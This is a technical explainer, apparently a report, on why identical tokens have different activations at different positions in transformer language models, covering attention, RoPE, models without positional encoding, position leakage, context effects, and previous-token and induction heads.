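# Token position in transformer interpretability: why the same token behaves differently at different positions, and how to analyse it

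## Tokens, positions and activations

In the sentence "The dog chased another dog", a transformer language model usually starts from the same list of numbers for both occurrences of "dog". It then computes separately at each position and soon has two different lists, one that depends only on "The dog" and one that depends on the whole sentence. The model uses the first list to predict the word after "The dog" and the second to predict what follows the full sentence.

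Interpretability research studies these internal numbers to find out what a model has computed and how the result shapes its output. The numbers differ between token positions, so a researcher who wants to know, for example, whether a model represents a statement as false has to choose which positions in the statement to examine. Different choices can give different answers about the same model.

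A token is the unit of text that a model processes, often a whole word or part of one. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.1 models splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew" (*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, 2026). A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from 0. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0, which moves every other token along by one. The dog sentence comes from Hugging Face's tutorial *You could have designed state of the art positional encoding* (2024), whose code reads the two "dog" tokens at positions 2 and 5. One reader objected that they are at 1 and 4, having counted from "The" because the tutorial's text did not show the BOS token.

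### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer is a stack of layers, or blocks, with the same structure but different learned weights. The activation at layer l and position t, written h(l,t), is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model holds for position t after block l. Layer 0 is the input to the first block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, so the six tokens of the dog sentence (including BOS) give a grid of 33 rows and 6 columns, or 198 vectors. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

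Single neurons fit the same grid. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, indexes a neuron's activation by layer and token position, so one neuron has six values on this sentence. The claim "This neuron responds to dogs" is therefore incomplete without the positions at which the neuron responds.

Papers number layers differently. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) counts the first block as layer 0 and gives depth as a percentage. In a 32-block model, its "60% depth" is layer 18, which corresponds to h(19,t) when the input is counted as layer 0.

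### One position through one block

Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (many papers call it an MLP). Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Leaving out the normalisation that rescales each vector before a part reads it, the update at position t is:

```
mid(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + Attention( h(l−1,0), …, h(l−1,t) )
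h(l,t)   = mid(l,t) + FeedForward( mid(l,t) )
```

In both lines, attention or the feed-forward network adds its output to the old vector. So h(l,t) is the input vector at position t plus everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added at that position in blocks 1 to l. Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream. What one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block's output cancels it, so a late activation can still contain information that an early block added.

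Attention runs as several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and the block adds up their outputs. For one head:

```
q(t) = W_Q h(l−1,t)      k(j) = W_K h(l−1,j)      v(j) = W_V h(l−1,j)

score(t,j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d      if j ≤ t
score(t,j) = −∞                    if j > t

a(t,j) = exp(score(t,j)) / Σ_i exp(score(t,i))

output(t) = W_O Σ_j a(t,j) v(j)
```

The vector q(t) is the query of the position that the head is updating. Every position j has a key k(j) and a value v(j). The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and d is the number of entries in each. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by √d because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients too small to train well. The third step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive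 weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, mapped by W_O back to the size of the residual stream.

The second line for the score is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, if "dog" at position 2 has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for BOS, "The" and itself, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. "Chased", "another" and the later "dog" have scores of minus infinity, so their weights are zero because exp(−∞) is 0. The activations at position 2 therefore don't depend on any later tokens. At position 5, the same head averages over six tokens instead of three.

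In this formula, the weights a(t,j) determine which positions a head reads from, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them and in what form. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe heads as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. An attention plot shows only the weights, so it shows where the information comes from but not what it is.

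Unlike attention, the feed-forward network reads only the vector at its own position. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The weights are the same at every position, so equal input vectors at two positions produce equal outputs. Any information about the earlier dog in the vector for "dog" at position 5 must therefore have come through attention, in this block or a lower one. The feed-forward network can then transform that information further.

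A block produces several vectors per position. Odonnat and colleagues recorded eight: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention part, the three stages of the feed-forward network and the two additions. They ran more than 144,000 tests on vision and language models to see which of these vectors best supported a simple classifier. Compared with using the residual stream after the last block, choosing both the layer and the vector within the block gave substantially larger gains than choosing only the layer. Because "the activation at layer 20" can refer to several vectors, this report uses h(l,t) only for the residual stream after block l.

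Some recent models use this kind of attention in only some of their layers. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it in one of every four. The other three compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which they correct slightly at each new token. The model still has a grid with one vector per layer and position, and information still flows only from earlier positions to later ones. But those three layers don't keep a separate key and value for each earlier token, so they have no ordinary attention weight a(t,j) to look up.

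### From the last layer to the next token

After the last block, the model multiplies h(L,t), where L is the number of blocks, by an unembedding matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the token at position t+1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this process step by step. In the dog sentence, the last-layer activation at position 2 gives the prediction for position 3, where the text has "chased", and the one at position 5 gives the prediction for position 6, which does not exist yet. A single pass over the text gives all six predictions. Training uses all of them, while generating a continuation requires only the last.

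This shift by one affects what an activation contains. Near the input, h(l,t) is mostly about the token at position t. Near the output, it has to support a prediction of the next token. The EEG study took its context-dependent word vectors from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and avoided the last layer because that layer presumably reflects expectations about the next token more strongly. *ReverseEOL* (2026), on making text representations from language models, raises a similar concern that the vector of a text's last token is biased towards predicting what comes next and away from the meaning of the input.

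### How the model gets token order

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on a token's position. Scores are computed from the content of the vectors, so without a mask or any other source of order, shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. The Hugging Face tutorial demonstrates this with the dog sentence. It passes the input vectors of Llama 3.2 1B through an attention layer with random weights and no mask. The outputs for the two "dog" tokens are identical because their queries are equal and are compared with the same six keys. When another reader reran the code with a causal mask, the outputs differed.

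Positional encoding is any method of giving the model information about token order, and three families matter for what follows. In the oldest, the model adds to each token's input vector a second vector that depends only on the position; Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs from sines and cosines, and GPT-2 learns its own. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, leaves the input vectors alone and rotates queries and keys inside each attention head, so that their match depends on the distance between the tokens. The third family has no positional encoding and gets order from the causal mask or from other parts of the architecture. (BLOOM, an older model, falls outside all three: it subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with distance.)

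RoPE has been the usual choice in open models since about 2022, judging by the published designs listed in *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026). Llama and Qwen models use it. Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding and relies on layers with a decaying memory. Mixing approaches across layers has also become common. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares 22 models and lists Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-3 as applying RoPE in every layer, while SmolLM3 and Command R7B omit it from one layer in four.

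A model can in principle do without positional embeddings because the causal mask lets it infer position. A head that spreads its attention evenly puts a third of it on the BOS token from position 2 and a sixth from position 5, and later layers can use the difference. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes such models as able to express as much as others, but finds that they learn position-dependent behaviour more slowly. A model with RoPE had lower loss than one without positional embeddings throughout training on 16 billion tokens.

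The family of position encoding determines whether identical tokens have different activations in the bottom row of the grid. In GPT-2, h(0,2) and h(0,5) differ for the two "dog" tokens because the model adds a different position vector to each. In a model with RoPE or no position encoding, the two activations are identical, and the first difference appears in the output of the first attention layer.

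### Three things called an embedding

The word "embedding" causes confusion because papers use it for three different objects. One is a token's input vector, which is a row in a table with one row for each item in the vocabulary. This vector doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "dog" has the same input vector in every sentence.

"Embedding" can also mean the contextual activation h(l,t) at some later layer. Elhage and colleagues avoid this usage because the word suggests a vector about a single token, while residual-stream vectors often hold information about tokens at other positions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how far these vectors move away from a fixed word vector in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He compared the vectors for the same word in different sentences and found that they were less alike at higher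 layers.

In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for even two random words point in almost the same direction, so Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the similarity of random words. After a similar correction, the best single fixed vector for a word explained on average less than 5% of the variance among its occurrences, in every layer of all three models. The vectors for words such as "the" and "of" varied among the most, although these words hardly have multiple meanings, which suggests that variety of context affects this variation more than ambiguity does. The models are old, and the study did not try to separate the effect of a word's position from the effect of the words around it.

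The remaining use of activations is to represent a whole text as one vector, which search engines can compare with others. A decoder-only model does not produce this vector itself, so users have to build it from the grid of activations. *ReverseEOL* describes the common method, which is to take the last token's activation at a chosen layer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) lists other methods that average over positions, layers or both. The choice can change results. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores text on environmental, social and governance themes. It found that the last token worked best for the environmental task, while taking the largest value of each signal across all tokens worked best for the other two.

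### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a language model's activations, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the language model is running and measures the effect on the output.

Probes and interventions support different conclusions. An accurate probe shows that information is present at a particular layer and position, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that the model uses the information. Their example of an intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. Given "Rome is in", the model would continue with "Italy". If the researcher replaces the output of one feed-forward network with its output from a run on "Paris is in", the model continues with "France"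 instead.

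## Why the same token has different activations at different positions

The two "dog" tokens in "The dog chased another dog" have different position numbers and different words before them. Either difference can change an activation. The two differences occur together in ordinary text, because a later token always has more text before it.

### Position vectors at the input

In GPT-2-style models, the activations differ before the first block has run, because the input is the token's vocabulary vector e(t) plus the learned position vector p(t):

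```
h(0,t) = e(t) + p(t)
```

The two "dog" tokens have the same vocabulary vector, so subtracting their activations cancels it and leaves h(0,5) − h(0,2) = p(5) − p(2). Two "cat" tokens at positions 2 and 5 would differ by the same vector. A researcher can therefore separate token from position by subtraction at layer 0.

The first attention layer mixes them. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write its score, before scaling, as a sum of four products:

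```
q(t) · k(j) =  W_Q e(t) · W_K e(j)      token with token
             + W_Q e(t) · W_K p(j)      token with position
             + W_Q p(t) · W_K e(j)      position with token
             + W_Q p(t) · W_K p(j)      position with position
```

A head that relies on the last product can attend to the previous position whatever the tokens are. The values also contain position vectors, because v(j) = W_V (e(j) + p(j)), so attention can copy information about position j into the activation at position t. The normalisation steps and the first feed-forward network are nonlinear, so after them the token and position parts no longer simply add. The difference between "dog" activations at two positions then generally differs from the difference between "cat" activations at the same two positions.

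This design also limits the length of the text, because a model with learned position vectors has no vector for any position that did not occur in training.

### Why RoPE scores depend only on distance

In a RoPE model, the two "dog" tokens have the same query, key and value in the first attention layer. RoPE then rotates the query and the key by an angle proportional to their positions. For a head with only two entries per vector, and an angle of θ per position, the score works out as follows (leaving out the division by √d):

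```
R(x) = [ cos x   −sin x ]
       [ sin x    cos x ]

(R(tθ) q) · (R(jθ) k) = qᵀ R(tθ)ᵀ R(jθ) k
                      = qᵀ R(−tθ) R(jθ) k
                      = qᵀ R((j−t)θ) k
```

The second step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the third because two rotations in a row add their angles. The score therefore depends on the two positions only through their difference, j − t. For example, if q and k are both (1, 0) and θ is 0.1 radians, a query at position 5 and a key at position 2 have a score of cos(0.3), or about 0.955. A query at position 105 and a key at position 102 have the same score.

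Real heads have more entries, which RoPE splits into pairs, rotating each pair at its own speed. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* gives the speed of pair m as b^(−2(m−1)/d) radians per token, where d is the number of entries in the head and b is commonly 10,000. In a head with 128 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Each pair's contribution depends only on distance, so their sum does too. The paper also notes that heads that attend to a fixed distance, such as the previous token, mainly use the fast pairs, while heads that match content mainly use the slow pairs, whose angles hardly change over short distances.

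Adding 100 to every position number passed to a RoPE model doesn't change the distances between tokens, so all activations should stay the same apart from rounding errors. In GPT-2, the same change selects different position vectors.

### How absolute position comes back

The derivation covers scores, but a head averages its values using the weights that the softmax makes from those scores. Absolute position re-enters at this step, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* Suppose that a head's score is some function f of the distance between query position i and key position j, and of nothing else. The weight is then:

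```
a(i,j) = exp(f(i−j)) / Z(i)

Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))
```

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator depends on i itself because it has i + 1 terms, one for each position from 0 to i that the causal mask lets position i attend to.

Take f(d) = −d, a head that prefers recent tokens. The weight of a token on itself is exp(0)/Z(i), or 1/Z(i):

| Position i | Z(i) | Weight on itself |
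|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.368 + 0.135 = 1.503 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 1.578 | 0.634 |
| limit | 1.582 | 0.632 |

The first "dog" puts 66.5% of this head's attention on itself and the second puts 63.4%, although the head's scores contain no information about absolute position. The effect almost disappears after about ten tokens, because distant tokens add very little to Z(i). It lasts longer in a head that spreads its attention widely. If f is the same for all distances, Z(i) grows in proportion to i + 1, and the weight on each token falls from 1/3 at position 2 to 1/101 at position 100.

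A change in attention weights changes the output only if the values differ. In a text made of one repeated token, with no BOS token, all the values in the first layer are equal, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proves that, for such a text, a model without positional encoding gives the same output at every position. The outputs are also equal with RoPE, because it doesn't rotate the values.

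Adding a BOS token is enough to make the activations of repeated tokens differ. In the sequence BOS, "dog", "dog", "dog", the three "dog" tokens attend to BOS with weights of 0.269, 0.090 and 0.032 in the head with f(d) = −d. Each output is therefore a different mixture of the BOS value and the "dog" value, and the residual stream carries that difference to the next layer. From that layer on, queries and keys can differ by position even before RoPE rotates them.

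### How much absolute position trained models contain

Ruscio and colleagues call this dependence on absolute position leakage. They measured it in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 64 passages of Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. For every head they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position i and a key position j, and fitted two regressions to the attention scores. The baseline uses only the distance, with a separate free value for each distance that occurs. The full version adds i and j:

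```
leakage = R²(distance, i, j) − R²(distance)
```

R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains. The free values for distance matter because RoPE's scores are sums of cosines of the distance, which a straight line would fit badly. The full regression might then attribute to position variation that comes from distance. But i and j enter only as linear terms, so the measure can miss a score that rises and falls along the text.

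Averaged over heads, leakage was small, at 1.4% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. Leakage in individual heads reached 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. Llama's average was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so typical wording at the start of a passage can't explain the result.

Most of the leakage is at the beginning of the text. For queries at positions 0 to 4, it was between 0.25 and 0.31 in the three models. It fell to between 0.065 and 0.08 at positions 5 to 11, to about 0.03 at positions 12 to 24, and to 0.003 after position 200. This is roughly the pattern expected from the denominator Z(i), which changes fastest when it has few terms. In a RoPE model, comparing activations at positions 3 and 30 is therefore more of a concern than comparing them at positions 130 and 157.

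To find the sources of the leakage, the researchers changed the attention computation in every layer without retraining. When they removed the causal mask, every softmax denominator had the same number of terms, and leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the remaining leakage to the residual stream, where activations already vary with position, so the queries and keys computed from them do too. Part of this comes from the activation at position 0, which is the same for every text that starts with the same token. When they switched off RoPE's rotation instead, leakage rose to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its original value. Rotation seems to hide position information that the unrotated queries and keys contain.

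The size of the split is much less certain than its existence. The paper reports the residual-stream share in three ways:

| Model | All positions, averaged over heads | Query positions 0 to 4 | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 51% | 66% |

These figures are inconsistent. In Mistral, the share is about 50% at the first layer and rises to about 90% deeper in the network, and no weighted average of those values can be 12%. The columns must come from different samples or calculations. Mistral has the largest residual-stream share of the three models by one measure but falls far below Llama by another.

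The split also assumes that the two parts add up to the whole, which Ruscio and colleagues treat as approximately true. Removing the mask changes every activation in a network trained with it, so the part that remains may differ from the part that was there before. As indirect support for the assumption, they point out that removing RoPE's rotation and scrambling its rotation speeds raise leakage by nearly the same factor. The two factors are close in Mistral (2.14 and 2.12) but less so in Qwen (3.24 and 2.42). In Llama, leakage at positions 5 to 11 was slightly higher without the mask (0.090) than with it (0.080). If the parts added, the mask's contribution there would be negative, although the researchers put this difference within the margin of error.

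Attributing one part to the causal mask has another problem. The regressions predict scores before the softmax, and a head's softmax denominator can't affect its own scores. The mask can affect them only through what lower layers have written to the residual stream. It seems safer to read the two parts as leakage that disappears without the mask and leakage that remains, rather than as two separate routes into a score.

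Attempts to trace the leakage to one source failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the residual-stream direction that best predicts position in a linear model reduced leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the attention sink reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Removing one "position direction" from a RoPE model therefore doesn't guarantee that all position information is gone.

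### Models without positional encoding

The causal mask alone can give a model a good deal of information about token order. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared models of 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in their positional encoding. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10 without any encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors, and 12.51 with the best method, an attention penalty that grows with distance.

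They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1023. In the model without positional encoding, the first layer's probe did no better than chance. Position became predictable within four layers, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as the one for the model with learned position vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text.

The same researchers also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model uses token order, but not that it uses position numbers, because shuffling also breaks up the phrases in the text. Their comparison with a bidirectional model is more direct evidence that the causal mask provides position information. Without a causal mask or positional encoding, the bidirectional model had a perplexity of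 147, compared with about 4 with any of the encodings.

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one layer is enough, by choosing the weights by hand:

1. Every token's input vector has a 1 in its first entry. The second entry is 1 for BOS and 0 for all other tokens.
2. One head builds its keys from the first entry only, so all keys are equal and the head spreads its attention evenly.
3. The head's values copy the second entry, so only BOS contributes to the average. With t tokens visible, the output is 1/t.
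4. The feed-forward network converts 1/t into the position.

Later layers can then compare two such numbers to compute a score that depends on distance. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The researchers also compared attention patterns in trained models. Models without positional encoding were most similar to models with a learned bias for each distance, and least similar to models with RoPE or with position vectors at the input.

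Activations can carry information about position even without a BOS token. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors into an untrained model and could read position from its activations. An untrained head attends almost evenly, so at the m-th position it averages m independent vectors. Averaging cancels part of their random variation and leaves a variance proportional to 1/m. Later positions therefore have smaller attention outputs, and a probe can estimate position from their size.

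In trained models, the size of an activation is probably not the only signal of its position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) found that after training, size often did not follow the order of the tokens, and in one model's last layer the order was reversed. The paper proposes that position is instead reflected in the similarity between activations. Neighbouring positions average nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their activations point in similar directions. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one also had the more similar activation. The rate was about 50% for the input vectors, which is chance, and at least 80% after the first layer in models trained on four short tasks such as reversing a number. The inputs had only 9 to 22 tokens.

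Both signals weaken with length. The variance 1/m hardly changes between positions 900 and 1,000. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for similarity. With even attention, the outputs at positions 1,000 and 990 share 99% of their terms. The paper's formula gives them a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of about 0.995, compared with about 0.72 for positions 20 and 10.

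Many newer models, including Kimi K3, avoid the problem by mixing two kinds of layer. Some layers have no positional encoding and attend to the whole text. The others work locally, for example by attending only to the last 128 tokens. If a local layer weights those 128 tokens equally, its outputs at two positions ten tokens apart are averages that share 118 of their 128 terms, wherever they are in the text. Dawes and colleagues show that this similarity between neighbours passes through the residual stream to the layers without positional encoding, where it gives nearby tokens higher attention scores. In their models, which had up to about 350 million parameters, this preference for nearby tokens grew during training.

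Such mixed models mostly encode distance. Earlier work that the same paper cites found that probes could read absolute position from models with no positional encoding in any layer, but not from mixed ones. Enouen and Galhotra found a milder loss for order within a list. They gave three small models a list of 20 items and trained probes to read each item's place in it from layer 15. Accuracy was 94.8% with RoPE and full attention in every layer, 91.6% when half the layers used local attention but all had RoPE, and 82.7% when only the local layers had RoPE. Probes for which object belonged to each item were about 99% accurate in all three models, so the loss was specific to order.

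A model can also switch from one source of order information to another. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* removed RoPE from a model after 14,000 training steps and trained it for 2,000 more. By the end, the model's loss matched that of one that had kept RoPE for all 16,000 steps.

### The text before the token

For most tokens, the preceding words probably affect activations more than the position number does. The comparison is indirect because studies measure the two effects in different units. Past the first 25 tokens, leakage explained less than 2% of the variance in attention scores, while removing distant context visibly changes activations in most layers.

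The effect of context builds up over the layers. In the first block, attention can reach every earlier token, but each vector it reads contains information about only one token (plus a position vector in GPT-2). When the second "dog" reads from "chased" in this block, it gets information about that word alone. By the second block, the vector at "chased" can also contain information about "The dog", so the second "dog" can receive information about who did the chasing.

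Truncation experiments measure this build-up. In a post about how early layers process recent tokens, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recorded the residual stream at a token in a long prompt, then cut the prompt to its last few tokens and ran the model again. They subtracted the average activation to remove the large component that all activations in a model tend to share, then compared the two activations at each layer by cosine similarity.

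With the last five tokens kept, the similarity fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10, then levelled off, with a small rise at the last layer. The post's layer 0 is the output of the first block. Even there the similarity was below 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1 either, so some information from further back already arrives in the first block.

Early layers respond strongly to context, but mostly to the nearest few tokens. Keeping just the current token and BOS worked much less well than keeping five tokens, even after the first block. If early activations were similar only because the current token dominates them and each block changes little, keeping those two tokens should have worked nearly as well.

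Similarity varied widely between kinds of token. After the first block, with ten tokens kept, it was extremely high for word fragments and less common words, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. The researchers suggest that the model must join a fragment to its neighbours before distant context is of much use, while the meaning of a comma or "the" is clear without that step. The model may also store summaries of the preceding text at punctuation tokens. Whatever the reason, a full stop is a poor choice for someone who wants an activation that reflects only the last few words.

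Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) report in *Tokenized SAEs* that local text explains much of an activation. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation adequately throughout the network. Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the final activations of 38,000 prompts, in several models, with the activations of single tokens preceded only by BOS. At all layers, each prompt's activation was very similar to that of some single token, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest match. This similarity doesn't contradict the truncation results. Part of it may come from the common component that Google DeepMind subtracted, and an activation can point in nearly the same direction as that of its token alone and still differ in the smaller part that a probe needs.

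Other measurements also indicate that deeper layers use more context. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of activations in Llama 3.2-1B, a measure of how varied they are across texts, at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations of the same token in different contexts. The number of dimensions over which they varied rose and then fell in the early layers, and was stable after that.

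The predictions researchers can read from intermediate layers change in a similar way. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers favour words that are frequent in general, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), predictions from early layers tracked how surprising a word is given only the word before it, while predictions from later layers tracked how surprising it is given much more of the text.

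Truncating the text to test the effect of context also changes the token's position. Cutting the text before a token at position 200 down to ten tokens puts that token at about position 10, where the softmax has far fewer terms and where Ruscio and colleagues found much more leakage. The entropy study has the same problem, because its tokens with more context are also at later positions. Replacing the distant text with unrelated text of the same length would be a cleaner test. The token would keep its position number and its distance from BOS, so any change in its activation must come from the content of the earlier text.

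## How a token's position changes its effect on later predictions

In "The dog chased another dog", the model computes the next prediction from the last-layer activation at the second "dog", so that token can affect the prediction directly. The first "dog" is three positions back and can affect the prediction only through attention. Its effect depends on how strongly later positions attend to it and on what the attention heads copy from it.

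### What one head copies from one token

The output of an attention head at position i is a sum with one term for each token that the head can attend to. The term for token j is its contribution:

```
c(i,j) = a(i,j) W_O v(j)
```

The attention weight a(i,j) only scales the vector W_O v(j), so a high weight on a short vector adds little. Suppose that a head at the second "dog" attends only to BOS and "chased", and that the residual stream has just two entries:

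| Token j | Weight a(i,j) | W_O v(j) | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| "chased" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

Although BOS gets nine times as much attention as "chased", it contributes less than a fifth as much. Many trained heads put most of their attention on the first token, so an attention plot can make that token look more influential than it is.

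Length is also an incomplete measure, because two heads in the same layer can write opposite vectors for the same token, which cancel out. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) therefore add up a token's contributions over all heads, then score the token by how much smaller the layer's whole attention output would be without it. They measure size as the sum of the absolute entries. In the example, the whole output is (0.39, 0.4), with a size of 0.79. Removing "chased" would reduce the size by 0.70, and removing BOS would reduce it by 0.09, so "chased" has 89% of the total score with 10% of the attention.

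Where a head attends and what it copies are separate in the formula but seem to be related in trained models. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified replacements for the attention layers of an 18-layer model. Replacements that learned where to attend and what to copy together were generally easier to interpret than ones that learned first what to copy and then where to copy it. The researchers regard explaining where heads attend as the main unsolved problem. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the interesting step is how it comes to attend to one of the options.

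### Previous-token heads

Some attention heads attend to a relative position rather than to particular words. A previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one and copies information about the token there. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous position gets more attention on average than the position at any other distance. Most of these heads are only loosely specialised. The clearest case is head 11 in layer 4 (counting both from 0), which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together.

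If we replace GPT-2's learned position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, the model's output hardly changes and its main previous-token heads still find the previous token. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. This suggests that these heads don't rely only on matching individual position vectors, such as the vector for position 50 with the one for position 49.

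The precise order probably comes from a signal created by early heads, which spread their attention over all the preceding tokens. Under the causal mask, this produces the signal just as it does in models without positional encoding. Blocking every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the attention pattern of head 11 in layer 4, even when the original position vectors are kept.

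Head 2 in layer 2 uses this signal to attend to the previous token. Its scores rise with position, which alone would make it attend most to the current token. But it also lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, including the current token itself. Suppose the rising scores are 1, 2 and 3 for the tokens at t−2, t−1 and t, and only the current token loses 3 points. The final scores are then 1, 2 and 0. The mask excludes everything after t, so the head attends most to the previous token.

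Head 11 in layer 4 instead gives a high score directly to the previous token, and seems to combine the outputs of several earlier previous-token heads. Averaging the position signal in the residual stream over groups of ten positions just before layer 2 badly damages the attention pattern of head 2 in that layer, but doing the same just before layer 4 has little effect on head 11.

These details are specific to GPT-2 small. In RoPE models, previous-token heads can rely on the fast-rotating pairs instead.

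### Induction heads

Previous-token heads matter for prediction partly because they supply induction heads. An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the dog sentence, it would work as follows:

1. At position 3, a previous-token head adds to the activation for "chased" the information that the token before it was "dog".
2. At position 5, an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the second "dog" that matches keys containing "the token before was 'dog'".
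3. The head attends to position 3 and copies information about "chased", which makes "chased" more likely as the next token.

The first "dog" affects the prediction here through the activation at "chased". A researcher who looked only at attention from the second "dog" to the first would miss this route.

An intervention on GPT-2 small supports the link between the two kinds of head. In a prompt where "turtle" had followed "ninja", the model predicted "turtle" after a second "ninja" with 99% probability. The intervention redirected head 11 in layer 4 to send the information about "ninja" to the position of "pirate", and doubled the head's output. The model then predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. Doubling the output made the effect larger than redirection alone would have.

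*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) gave small trained models 500 tokens in random order, then repeated the one from the middle. The models were more likely to predict tokens that had appeared near the repeated one. Switching off the heads with high induction scores, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this tendency, while switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

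Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested larger models with prompts in which one token recurs at regular intervals among random tokens. Each prompt ends with that token, and the researchers measured the probability the model then gave to each token that had followed it earlier. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts to remove any effect of particular words. All seven models gave these followers higher probability than the other random tokens. Three of the models were recurrent or state-space models rather than ordinary transformers. These carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state, so induction heads can't be the only way to produce this behaviour. In the four transformers, removing induction heads reduced the followers' average probability more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, though the absolute differences were tiny, at most about 0.0002.

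### When a token has had two different continuations

If a token has occurred twice with different continuations, its position can decide which one the model predicts. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post, tested this in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks. Every prompt had 13 tokens. Token A came first at position 2, followed by B, and again at the end. In between, A occurred a second time, followed by C, and the experiment moved this pair along the prompt. The first and last of the seven arrangements were as follows, where each R is a different random token:

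```
Position   0    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11 12
First      BOS  R  A  B  A  C  R  R  R  R  R  R  A
Last       BOS  R  A  B  R  R  R  R  R  R  A  C  A
```

Across 2,000 random prompts per arrangement, B and C were about equally likely as the next token when the second A was at positions 4 to 7. From position 8 on, C became clearly more likely, while B's probability stayed about the same. The induction head's attention to C increased in the same way.

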